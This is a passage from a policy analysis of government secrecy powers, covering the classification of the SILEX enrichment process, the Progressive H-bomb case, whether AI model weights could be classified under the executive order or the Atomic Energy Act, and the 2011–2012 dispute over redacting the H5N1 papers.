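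An American classification order has little force in a Sydney laboratory, so the United States and Australia needed an agreement. President Clinton wrote to Congress about it in 1999, and the two governments signed it in May 2000, according to Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's public notice, *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001), is a few sentences long and does not identify the elements. Silex says the Australian government also classified the technology, which put the project under both countries' security rules.

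A department official told Secrecy News that the process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the result. They had good commercial reasons to accept it. Silex wanted to sell its process in the United States, where it could hardly build an enrichment plant without the government's cooperation, and secrecy also made the invention harder to copy. The case shows that classification of a private invention can work smoothly when the inventor wants the government as a partner, but it is poor evidence of what would happen with an inventor who wants to publish.

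The secrecy was also incomplete, covering the engineering but not the general idea, as with the government's own programmes. FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* describes an unclassified paper in which John Lyman of Los Alamos analysed the process four years after the decision.

Commercial progress was slow, mostly for reasons that had little to do with classification. USEC withdrew in 2003 to concentrate on centrifuges. Silex then licensed the process to a General Electric-led venture that became Global Laser Enrichment (GLE). In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses civilian nuclear plants, approved a full-scale laser plant at Wilmington, North Carolina. GLE never built it. GLE's *The Evolution of Laser Enrichment and Formation of GLE* attributes this to a weak fuel market with too much enrichment capacity. Silex and Cameco, a Canadian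 uranium producer, now own GLE.

Demand has since recovered. GLE tested the technology on a larger scale at Wilmington in 2025, and on 30 November 2026 the commission licensed a $1.76 billion plant at Paducah, Kentucky, which would reprocess depleted uranium left over from earlier enrichment. The review took 16 months, two fewer than planned, according to the NRC (2026). Local critics had complained about a lack of transparency, and a court case over the environmental review was dismissed (WKMS, *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah*, 2026). Twenty-five years after the classification decision, the process still has no commercial plant. GLE hopes to begin production by the end of 2030 but has not made its final investment decision (Fakti.bg, *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant*).

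### Was SILEX the only case?

GLE's company history calls SILEX the only privately owned technology classified under American law. Aftergood once made a similar claim but withdrew it after hearing from officials in a position to know.

One of them was Andrew Weston-Dawkes, then director of the Office of Classification. He told FAS that he could recall, offhand, at least one other case in which the government had classified privately generated information, involving "an AVLIS-like technology". He did not name its owner. Exxon and the engineering company Avco had a private programme of that kind in the 1970s, but nothing in his account shows that he meant theirs.

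His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, remembered an earlier example. In the early 1970s KMS Fusion, a Michigan company, was trying to produce fusion energy by firing lasers at small pellets of fuel. Siebert recalled that the government considered some of the company's technology classified "a long time before SILEX". He also warned that Wikipedia's account of the episode was inaccurate in many ways.

Weston-Dawkes added that officials had often approached private researchers to tell them their work needed review. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, published a notice asking "any person" working on isotope separation to report when a process had been demonstrated. The commission would then tell that person what was classified. The notice suggests that the government expected private inventors to produce nuclear secrets and had a procedure for such cases.

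These recollections are undocumented and leave open how formal the earlier decisions were, but they are enough to refute the claim that SILEX was the only such case. SILEX was the first case announced under the 1998 rule. Earlier decisions required no public notice, so nobody outside the government can say how many there were.

### United States v. Progressive

The SILEX owners consented to classification. The best-known attempt to use the Atomic Energy Act against someone who did not consent was in 1979, over an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the weapon's main principles from public sources, interviews and visits to nuclear facilities, and wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear policy. When *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish his article,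 the government sued to stop it.

Much of what Morland used was already public, and the government did not deny this. It argued that the article brought together "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The argument resembles the modern rule on compilations, under which harmless facts can together amount to a secret.

In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication of the hydrogen bomb article. This was a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which American courts presume unconstitutional. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the article was different because the Pentagon Papers concerned past events, while the article might cause grave and irreparable harm in the future, and because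 this time a federal law expressly allowed an injunction.

Warren accepted that the article was not a set of instructions and that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial effort, but he believed the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Wrongly stopping the magazine would take away some of its freedom to publish, at least for a time, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war. On that comparison, even a small probability of harm was enough to justify the ban. But a judge could reason in the same way about almost any claim of catastrophic risk, however weak the evidence.

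He also dealt quickly with the magazine's intentions. The Act requires at least a "reason to believe" that someone will use the information to injure the country. As Zhang and Henderson read the decision, the government met that requirement by showing that the information could be harmful. On that reading, a publisher's sincere belief that it is serving the public is no defence.

The ban lasted about six months. The magazine appealed, and its supporters found that the government had left sensitive weapons documents on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The government abandoned the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

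The appeals court therefore never ruled, and Warren's decision does not bind other courts. The case also did not test the power that the department used on SILEX. As FAS points out, Morland had pieced together something that the government had already discovered and classified, whereas SILEX was a new invention. Courts have not decided whether the government can classify a new private invention over its owner's objection and then stop the owner from publishing it.

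### Did the secrecy work?

No country is known to have made a weapon with laser-enriched uranium. But several have tried laser enrichment, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has documented some of their work.

Iran had the most serious secret programme to enrich uranium by laser. The IAEA reported in November 2003 that Iran had pursued laser enrichment since the 1970s, with equipment and help from foreign suppliers. Iran had carried out undeclared experiments with uranium at a pilot plant in 2002 and early 2003, then dismantled the equipment. In 2004 the agency reported that scientists at a South Korean government institute had secretly enriched a tiny quantity of uranium by laser in 2000. IAEA inspectors had earlier found that Iraq explored the method before the 1991 Gulf War but made little progress. France, Japan and South Africa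 ran programmes more openly, and none led to a commercial plant.

Secrecy did not stop the idea from spreading, but defenders of classification can reasonably argue that it helped keep foreign programmes from reaching production. Those programmes got no further than small experiments, and American classification guides kept secret the knowledge needed for production.

Livermore had the classified information, some $2 billion and more than two decades, and still did not deliver an economic plant. Iran had less money and worse equipment, so secrecy is not needed to explain its failure to build one. Cost matters less to a weapons programme than to a fuel company, which slightly weakens the comparison, but laser enrichment may still have been too hard.

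Other restraints also limited the spread of laser enrichment. Governments controlled exports of suitable lasers, and inspectors were looking for undeclared plants. A country that wanted a bomb also had a more dependable option in the centrifuge. Pakistan chose centrifuges after A. Q. Khan, an engineer, copied designs from a European enrichment company in the 1970s, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The designs were classified, but one person with access to them undid much of that protection. Kemp has argued that many countries could build simple centrifuges without such help, which would make secrecy less important still.

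The historical cases cannot settle the matter, because none involves a country that wanted laser enrichment, had the engineers to build it and lacked only the classified details. The record is also incomplete, and the gaps could mislead in either direction. Outsiders learned of South Korea's experiments because its government disclosed them when it accepted stricter inspections. A country that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret, and one that gave up early because it lacked information would leave little evidence.

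On this evidence, classification probably slowed the spread of engineering detail but did little to slow the spread of the idea. How much the delay mattered is unknown. The next 25 years may not resemble the last 25. The secrets were of limited use to a thief while nobody could make laser enrichment profitable. If the Paducah plant works, the secrets will be worth more, and many more people will need to know them.

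### Judging a risk whose details are secret

That prospect had caused an argument before the 2012 licence. Arms-control groups, including FAS, said that SILEX posed unusual proliferation risks that weighed against using it. Francis Slakey and Linda Cohen argued in *Nature* in 2010 that a laser plant might be small enough to escape detection, while electricity customers would save little. The same year the American Physical Society, the main professional body for US physicists, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require a proliferation risk assessment whenever a company applied to build an enrichment plant.

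The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the Wilmington plant without a proliferation assessment, and in 2013 it denied the petition to require one. It held that its existing rules on protecting information and nuclear material already dealt with the danger. Those rules address theft from the plant, but the critics were at least as concerned that a commercial success would show other countries the method was worth pursuing, even if no documents leaked.

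Neither side could prove its case in public. Estimating how easily a country could hide a SILEX plant requires knowing the plant's size, its electricity use and how hard its lasers are to make, but the important details are classified or proprietary. GLE had commissioned a review from outside experts but did not publish it. In 2016, the physicist Ryan Snyder attempted an independent assessment in the journal *Science & Global Security*. He had to model a similar process from open literature, so his findings apply to SILEX only to the extent that his model resembles the actual process.

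Secrecy thus gave an advantage to the people who already had access, most of whom worked for the company or for agencies that supported the project. They may well have been right, but a critic without a clearance could not check, and a supporter could dismiss any outside estimate as uninformed. Publishing a full assessment would also have been risky, because an accurate account of how to hide such a plant would help anyone who wanted to build one.

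Part 1045 of the department's rules offers a partial remedy. When it is important to inform the public as fully as possible, it directs officials to put the classified material in a separate addendum so that they can release the rest. The public part of such an assessment could have stated the questions, the reviewers' conclusions and their level of confidence, while cleared experts outside the company and the sponsoring agencies checked the addendum. Readers would still have had to take the technical findings on trust, but the experts checking them would have had less reason to want the plant built.

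## Applying classification to model weights

An official who wanted to classify a set of model weights would need authority under either an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act. The executive order covers many subjects but only information in which the government has a stake, while the Act covers only nuclear information, no matter who produces it. Neither mentions model weights, and no court is known to have applied either to them.

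### Executive Order 13526

Most of the government's non-nuclear secrets come under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama issued. It allows an official to classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has original classification authority, a power that agencies must delegate in writing to as few people as possible.
- The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone produce it.
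- The information concerns at least one of eight listed subjects.
- The official has reasonable grounds to expect that unauthorised disclosure could damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Two of the eight subjects could apply to a scientific model: "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. The first is broad enough to cover almost any capable model, so a decision would usually depend on the damage that releasing the weights could cause. The official would have to describe what a hostile user could do with the weights, not just observe that someone might misuse the model, and the evidence would have to come from tests.

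As with nuclear secrets, an official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must not classify the information, although the order gives nobody a right to enforce this in court. The rule works well for an unpublished report, which an official can classify later if the need for secrecy becomes clear, but less well for a model that a laboratory is about to publish. However, a decision not to classify a model doesn't require the laboratory to release it, so the laboratory can withhold it while testing continues.

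Under Section 1.7(b), officials may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". A laboratory could rely on this rule for a new genome model, since most of its uses would be in medicine and agriculture. If tests then showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the connection to national security would be clear and the rule would no longer protect it.

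The order also requires the official to set a date or event that ends the classification. An official who cannot settle on an earlier date normally sets ten years, and may go up to 25. Others might match a model much sooner than that, so the official could instead end the classification when another model that does as well on the same tests is publicly released.

Officials have little power to reverse a release. Once the government has declassified and published information, they may reclassify it only if, among other conditions, they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. They could not do that with weights that thousands of people had downloaded.

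### What neither power covers

The executive order does not cover a model of toxic chemicals that a company trains with its own money, data and computers, however dangerous the model is. The Atomic Energy Act can reach private work, as it did with SILEX, but it applies to nuclear subjects, so no information about a pathogen or a nerve agent is automatically classified when it is created. The Code of Federal Regulations also lists chemistry, biology and medicine among the basic sciences that officials should presume to be unclassified.

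| Who trained the model | Nuclear subject | Biology or chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| The government, or someone working for it | The Act or the order | The order only |
| A private developer working independently | The Act only | Neither |

(The government can also impose secrecy on a patent application, but nobody has to patent a model.)

The order applies less clearly to grant-funded models. A university that trains a model with federal money and keeps ownership of it may or may not have produced it "for" the government. Under the order, a grantee or contractor who believes a result needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. This procedure helps only if the grantee recognises the danger. The status of Genesis-Science-1 is even less clear, because a private company is training it with the national laboratories' help.

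Even the Act does not cover every model with a nuclear use. The department's rules presume that magnetic confinement fusion and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified. Among the models the Genesis Mission might produce, one that predicted the performance of an enrichment process would be much more likely to be classified than one that helped run a fusion experiment.

### Can weights be born secret?

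Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act might already apply to some general-purpose models. They first argue that a model's output may communicate Restricted Data if it explains how to build a nuclear weapon, even if the model put the explanation together from public sources. They compare this to John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information. By their account, the government classified his work.

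They then extend the argument to weights. If training has embedded nuclear secrets in an open-weight model and the public can retrieve them, the weights might be born secret from the moment they encode those secrets. If a company hosts the model and can prevent it from revealing the secrets, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

This is a sensible account of who would break the law. The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data, and a host with an effective filter communicates none, whereas a developer who publishes the weights discloses everything in them. The account is less convincing about what is classified, because the department's rules apply to anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. A secret report remains secret when locked in a safe, and a filter is rather like a safe. If the published weights would be classified,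 the same file on the host's computers should be too. The host would then need cleared staff and an approved facility, which would make it very hard to offer the model to the public.

The rules separate information, meaning facts, data or knowledge, from the medium that holds it, and weights are a medium. The most workable test available for whether weights contain a secret is whether a tester can retrieve it, provided that the government specifies how hard testers must try. If a tester gets a model to output a secret, its weights plainly contain one. A failed attempt can't fully rule one out, because another tester might succeed with a better method.

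Developers without a clearance would struggle to apply classification rules, because they cannot tell a real weapons secret from a plausible mistake and people who know the difference are not allowed to confirm it informally. Zhang and Henderson think private conversations with officials might work for a handful of large companies, but they want published thresholds and a clear process for everyone else. They also want the government to evaluate AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets by doing research with outside tools. The born-secret doctrine fits those systems poorly, since the secret might not exist anywhere until the system works it out, and a physics student's ability to design a bomb is not itself classified.

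Zhang and Henderson also suggest that only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" might be secret. Officials similarly mark secret paragraphs in documents so that others can separate them from the rest. But nobody knows how to divide a finished model's weights by topic. Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because developers can store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, which works only alongside the original weights. A laboratory could classify the adapter and leave the original model open.

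### Models trained on classified data

People who work with classified information often have to classify new documents because their sources were classified, a practice called derivative classification. Under the executive order, anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises classified information must copy its markings onto the new document. If the sources have different declassification dates, the new document takes the latest. The Department of Energy's rules for nuclear secrets also cover classified information that someone has "generated in new form", which fairly describes what training does to data.

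A model trained on secret data is secret only if its weights contain or reveal something classified. An average of a thousand secret measurements may reveal none of them, but language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and repeat them. Until a reviewer has decided whether a model is classified, the department's rules require everyone to protect it at the highest classification level it might contain. A reviewer cannot clear weights by reading them, so in practice a model trained on secret data will probably continue to be treated as secret.

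The three nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have faced part of this problem. They built a prototype language model called Chandler by federated training, in which each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data instead of pooling it. Software then collects the updated weights, averages them into a single model and sends it back for another round. insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model*, which carries Sandia's account, reports that the laboratories' computing executives signed a memorandum of understanding to allow the transfer of weights.

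The laboratories evidently found weights easier to share than data, but they did not treat the weights as harmless. Researchers are still working to prevent the model from memorising or replicating the data. If it memorises any, a laboratory that receives the weights also receives some of the other laboratories' data. The arrangement is also a poor precedent for public release, because all three parties are weapons laboratories. Chandler was a pilot project, and an official at the National Nuclear Security Administration described training on classified datasets as something the agency "is going to need".

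The Defense Department has been cautious about the same step. According to The Decoder's summary of a March 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*, officials were discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, the department had allowed models to process such data but not to be trained on it. It planned to test this training with unclassified data first.

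Running a model does not change its weights, so using a commercial model for secret work does not make the model secret. Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, moved to a classified network in 2025 and by August was running OpenAI's o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* describes the machine as a shared resource for all three weapons laboratories. Its users include researchers studying how plutonium ages (Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer*). A researcher's question and the model's answer may both be classified, but neither is added to o3's weights. The same applies to the models from eight companies that the Pentagon had approved for secret networks by May 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026).

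There is little public guidance on when weights themselves become classified. A national security memorandum that President Biden issued in 2024 called for guidance on several problems with AI, including "challenges associated with classification and compartmentalization", according to Biometric Update's *White House issues policy directive on defense intelligence use of AI*. President Trump rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders agencies to set up exchanges for AI data and models that are accessible from several secure networks. Such an exchange needs a rule for how each model is classified. The public text contains no such rule, but there may be one in the promised classified annex or in classification guides that outsiders cannot read.

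### Secrets made from public facts

A developer who uses only public data avoids derivative classification, but the rules on combining facts may still apply. Under the nuclear rule on compilations, a large collection of harmless items can become secret as a whole. A companion rule, classification by association, applies when someone combines a few unclassified facts in a way that makes a classified statement.

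For other subjects, the executive order lets officials classify a compilation if it reveals an additional relationship that meets the ordinary tests for secrecy and that the individual items do not reveal. Finding relationships that individual items do not reveal is much of the purpose of a scientific model. Each genome in a public database may be harmless, but a model trained on thousands of them can learn relationships between sequences and their effects that no single record shows. Pointing out that all the training data was public is therefore not a complete answer to a proposal to classify a government-trained model.

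The idea would cover far too much if applied loosely, because every good model finds relationships in its data. Officials would still have to identify a particular relationship and explain how revealing it would cause harm. If several downloadable models can already reveal the same relationship, classifying one more would achieve little.

The rules also forbid people handling nuclear secrets from marking a compilation portion by portion, because the secret lies in the whole. If officials classified a model as a compilation, they would have to classify the entire file.

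### Classifying other people's research

Neither power would let the government classify a private laboratory's biological model or its research on better training methods. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider whether Congress should create a power to classify AI research, including work done outside government.

They think that courts would treat using such a power to stop publication as a "classic prior restraint". The First Amendment protects academic research and probably, to a lesser degree, commercial research. Whether weights themselves are protected speech is a separate question. Classification alone does not stop an outsider from publishing. The Pentagon Papers were already classified when newspapers obtained them, and the government still had to ask the courts for an order to stop publication. It lost because it could not show that publication would surely cause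 "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

The government won an order in the *Progressive* case, but that decision binds no other court. The government could also show exactly what a hydrogen bomb does, as Mark and Scher point out. In 2025 they found no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI, and they doubted that speculative risks, even of human extinction, would justify a restraint. A narrow order against publishing a specific, tested method of making a weapon would have a much better chance than a general ban on AI research.

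Mark and Scher's case for a statute starts with the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. An agency that tried to base a secrecy regime for AI on older laws would probably lose in court. They offer the Atomic Energy Act as a model and suggest that any new law include provisions to justify the restraints it imposes. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking would be too slow for AI.

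Mark and Scher argue from history that secrecy helped to contain nuclear weapons. They note that physicists began withholding results before the government required it. One unpublished measurement from 1940 showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and spent the rest of the war trying to use heavy water, which they could not obtain in sufficient quantity. Secrecy worked in this case, but the case involved one important result known to a small group, most of whom wanted to keep it from Germany. AI research has far more participants, and many of them make their reputations by publishing. Mark and Scher also point out that no non-state group is known to have a nuclear weapon. Secrecy may have contributed to this, but so did the difficulty of obtaining fissile material.

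A statute would also be hard to enforce after a leak. A trial can force the government to reveal or confirm more secrets, so officials often use administrative penalties instead, such as firing the leaker or revoking a clearance. Those penalties don't work against an independent researcher who has no government job or clearance.

### The example model under both powers

The Atomic Energy Act does not apply to the example model, which learns patterns in DNA, even if the laboratory also works on nuclear weapons. The executive order could apply. The laboratory trained the model for the government, so its copy meets the ownership condition. It is less certain whether the university's copy does, and that might depend on the terms of the partnership.

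The model would not inherit a classification from the controlled data, because that collection is restricted to approved people but is not classified. To classify the model, officials would have to identify damage that its capabilities could cause. On the facts given, they probably could not, because a general ability to predict DNA sequences is basic research and nobody has shown how releasing the model would hurt the country.

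Suppose testers then found that the model gave a trained biologist substantial help towards a biological weapon, well beyond what public tools offered. An official could now describe the damage and cite weapons of mass destruction as the subject, and the exemption for basic research would no longer apply. If the laboratory had published the weights before that test, classifying them would come too late. Classification would also not restrict a private company that trained an equivalent model.

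The result would be different for a version trained further on Restricted Data. Suppose a weapons laboratory adapts a copy to study genetic damage among people who worked at a plutonium plant. Officials cannot classify information that bears solely on workers' health, but the exposure records also reveal details of critical production steps, which are presumed to be Restricted Data. The laboratory would have to train the new version on a classified system and keep it there until someone with the proper authority reviewed it. Adding a filter would not change the model's status, and Restricted Data has no automatic declassification date.

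The original weights would stay unclassified, because they contain nothing from the plant's records. The laboratory could make this separation more useful by storing the weight changes from the new training in an adapter. Better still, it could remove the production details from the records before training. That might lose some of the information about exposure, but the reviewer could then check a dataset instead of ten billion weights.

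### What secrecy would cost

Anyone who wanted to use classified weights would need a clearance, a work-related need and access to an approved system. Many of the people who would find a genome model most useful, such as hospital researchers and vaccine developers, have none of these. Classifying weights would restrict access somewhat as moving the Venado computer to a classified network did. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) describes a year of varied research on the machine before the planned move. Afterwards, scientists without access to that network could no longer use it.

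Classification would also prevent independent biologists from testing the model for errors or challenging the evidence that it was dangerous. The executive order encourages people with authorised access to contest a classification they think is wrong, and they can appeal to an interagency panel, but the strongest critics may well lack access. The laboratory could reduce the problem by publishing as much as possible about the tests and putting the sensitive results in a classified addendum, which the order requires officials to use whenever practicable. It might also release a weaker model trained without the sensitive data, which scientists could study freely, though they would learn little about the classified model's dangerous abilities.

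The foreign student on the example project would almost certainly have to leave, because security clearances generally go only to citizens. If officials classified the model halfway through, the student might also lose their thesis, and the university might have to withdraw if it does not accept classified research. The student would still know how the team had built the model, and might already have a copy.

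## Publication review: the H5N1 papers of 2011–2012

In December 2011 the United States government tried a milder restriction than classification on two papers about bird flu. It asked the authors and their journals to publish the conclusions without the details, and said it would find a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. NSDD-189 has no category between classified and open research. Four months later the government dropped the request and agreed to full publication.

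The two studies, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed that altered H5N1 influenza viruses could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers commonly use ferrets to judge how flu might spread among people.

Until then people had caught H5N1 almost entirely from birds. About 60% of patients with confirmed infections had died. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, points out that the true rate is probably much lower because this figure leaves out unconfirmed cases. Nobody had known whether the virus could spread easily among mammals. Health agencies had good reason to want the answer, but an account of how to make the virus spread that way might also help someone who wanted to start an epidemic.

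### A board that could only advise

The government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which it had set up in 2005. The idea for the board came from a National Academies panel that Congress had requested after the anthrax letters of 2001. The panel's 2004 report listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved close scrutiny, including any that made a pathogen spread more easily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which manages the board, had also paid for both H5N1 studies.

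The board had no legal power to stop an article or require changes to it (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It had reviewed a few sensitive papers before. The first two, in 2005, described the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, and the board recommended publishing both in full.

Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. According to Enemark, the editors of *Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to NIH, which passed it to the board in October 2011. *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a *Nature* article reprinted in *Scientific American*, describes the board's review. On 12 October couriers began delivering the two manuscripts to eight members, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with about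 two dozen non-voting members and advisers. Over five and a half weeks they exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

On 21 November the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never before recommended withholding any part of a paper. One member, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall, had at first thought redaction a slippery slope, but decided that the experiments were too easy to copy. Another, the public-health researcher Michael Osterholm, stressed that nobody could take the details back once they were out.

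NIH announced the recommendation on 20 December in a press statement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The agency said that the Department of Health and Human Services agreed with the board and had sent its "non-binding recommendations" to the authors and editors. Both journals held the papers back, though their editors worried about keeping the details from flu researchers who needed them.

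The scientists and journals complied with a request they could have refused. Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing*, a policy analysis from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, suggests that NIH's control of research money makes it hard for scientists and journals to resist. That is more convincing for the scientists than for the journals, which do not depend on grants. But editors had faced political criticism over earlier papers, including a congressman's resolution against *Science* in 2002, and had reason to fear that a refusal would lead to legislation.

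### From redaction to full publication

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They later extended the pause to about a year. It allowed time for discussion but did not affect the two papers, because their experiments were already finished.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and heard from the authors. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these papers and said they preferred full publication, once there was a plan for explaining the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. Most participants were academic flu researchers, and Tu counts only one bioethicist. They were best able to judge what a skilled reader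 could work out from a redacted paper, but many also had a professional interest in open publication, and few were experts on terrorism.

At the end of February the department asked the board to reconsider. The board met on 29 and 30 March to review revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. The health secretary and the NIH director, Francis Collins, accepted the advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier's appeared in *Science* in June, after a separate dispute with the Dutch government.

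### Why redaction failed

The plan depended on a system for sharing the withheld details, but no such system existed. NIH's December statement said only that the government was "working to establish a mechanism". John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, later told a critical congressman that the government had never needed one because the board had never before advised against publishing anything. That was true, but the board had recommended planning for restricted publication in 2007, and the government had largely ignored the recommendation.

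Participants at the Geneva meeting said that a system for sharing the details would require someone to decide who qualified to receive them, by what criteria, and which organisation would be in charge. The details would then have to reach laboratories in many countries, whose staff would have to keep them confidential. The participants did not think anyone could arrange this in the short time available, but accepted that the world might need such a system for future research.

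Critics of redaction also thought it would hide little, because the studies had used familiar techniques and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. But if experts could fill the gaps so easily, redaction would have hindered legitimate flu researchers less than the critics claimed. It would have worked mainly against people with some training but not enough to reconstruct the work, the group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in their "Goldilocks zone". Nobody knew how many such people wanted to cause an epidemic.

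Withholding the details also created a less obvious problem under export law. American rules control some technical knowledge about dangerous pathogens but exempt openly published research, so unpublished information may need a licence before it is sent abroad. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, a later article on another disputed virus experiment, concludes that these controls would have kept the H5N1 details from health officials in other countries. By asking the journals to omit the details, the government had removed the exemption that would have made them legal to share without a licence. Officials could have licensed recipients one at a time, but that would have been slow, and Fouchier's work also faced Dutch export rules.

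Collins told the board in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Many of the intended recipients worked for public health agencies or state universities, so a journalist or anyone else might be able to demand a copy of the details they received under national law. An American request for confidentiality would not necessarily be a ground for refusal.

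The plan also threatened a framework that WHO's member states had agreed on in 2011 after years of negotiation. Under it, countries share samples of flu viruses and receive a share of the benefits, such as vaccines, in return. To officials in Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, redacting the papers sounded like withholding information. If such countries stopped sending samples, flu surveillance could lose far more than it would gain from the two papers.

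Tu also objects on security grounds that hundreds of scientists would have qualified for access, possibly including some of the most dangerous people. Bruce Ivins, who the FBI concluded sent the anthrax letters, had studied anthrax in government laboratories for decades and would surely have been on any list of approved anthrax researchers. A covert weapons programme inside a foreign national laboratory could also claim a legitimate need. This is a good reason not to expect too much of an access list, but a weaker reason to have none, since a list would still exclude most of the world and record who had received what.

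Enemark later proposed a system for the European Union in which a government unsure about a paper could license its authors to send the complete findings to named recipients without publishing them. To prevent suspicions of secret weapons work, the government would also pass the findings to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. This step might reassure diplomats, but it would give the details to well over a hundred governments, including any that were breaking the treaty.

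Although NSABB had given up on redacting these papers, its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) urged the government to quickly build a system for sharing withheld methods with approved readers, and the dissenters agreed. Paul Keim, the acting chair, and several colleagues said that controlled access would still have been their first choice. An approved reader in 2012 would have had to learn the methods to use them, and nobody could then have controlled where they went. Hosted access would solve part of this problem for AI models, because users can run a model without receiving its weights.

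### Why the board changed its mind

The March meeting began with two hours of silent reading. Over the two days the members questioned both authors, heard from health officials and flu experts, and received a classified security briefing. The majority gave four main reasons for publishing:

- The revised papers did not appear to give anyone the means to cause harm in the near term, because the viruses they described did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.
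- New, unpublished evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in the field suggested that the findings could help health agencies to watch for dangerous strains and prepare vaccines.
- Withholding the findings could damage the international cooperation on which flu surveillance depends.
- Both laboratories had worked under rigorous safety conditions.

The last reason is irrelevant if the worry is that a reader will misuse the research, since a terrorist would not be working in the Rotterdam or Wisconsin laboratories.

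Unlike the majority, the six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper gave immediate and direct help to someone who wanted to misuse it, and that his altered viruses appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain they came from. They also doubted the paper's benefits. H5N1 might evolve quite differently in nature, in which case surveillance teams could waste effort looking for the wrong changes. They also thought existing surveillance was too weak to catch a fast-spreading flu before it was out of control. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper, which described a hybrid based on a less dangerous virus.

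The board reversed its position after revisions that mostly clarified the manuscripts. Fouchier's revision made clear that ferrets infected with his virus through the air had not died of it, which some readers of the first version had not understood. He also had more space to explain the public-health benefits and said he had added new epidemiological evidence, according to *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota. Kawaoka said more about what his results meant for surveillance. The methods stayed in, and the board now recommended publishing them. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against Fouchier's paper, said he had seen no new data that made the virus look less transmissible or less virulent.

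Much of the change was therefore in how the board judged the papers. That judgement rested partly on evidence that was not in them and that outsiders could not examine, such as the unpublished field data and the security briefing. The board also changed how it described its test. In January its members had written that the likely harm of full publication exceeded the benefit. In March the board said it supported open communication unless misuse posed a "significant and near-term risk", or a risk so great that no benefit could justify it. An uncertain but very large danger counts heavily against publication under the January test, whereas under the March test, doubt about whether anyone could use the information soon counts in favour.

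The board's options had also changed. In November its members chose redaction over full publication. By the end of March, officials had convinced them that redaction was impractical, which left only publishing in full or not at all. A member whose opinion of the danger never changed could have preferred redaction in November and publication in March. Keim said that even the 12 members who voted to publish Fouchier's paper were uneasy. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the board had been wrong about the risk in November.

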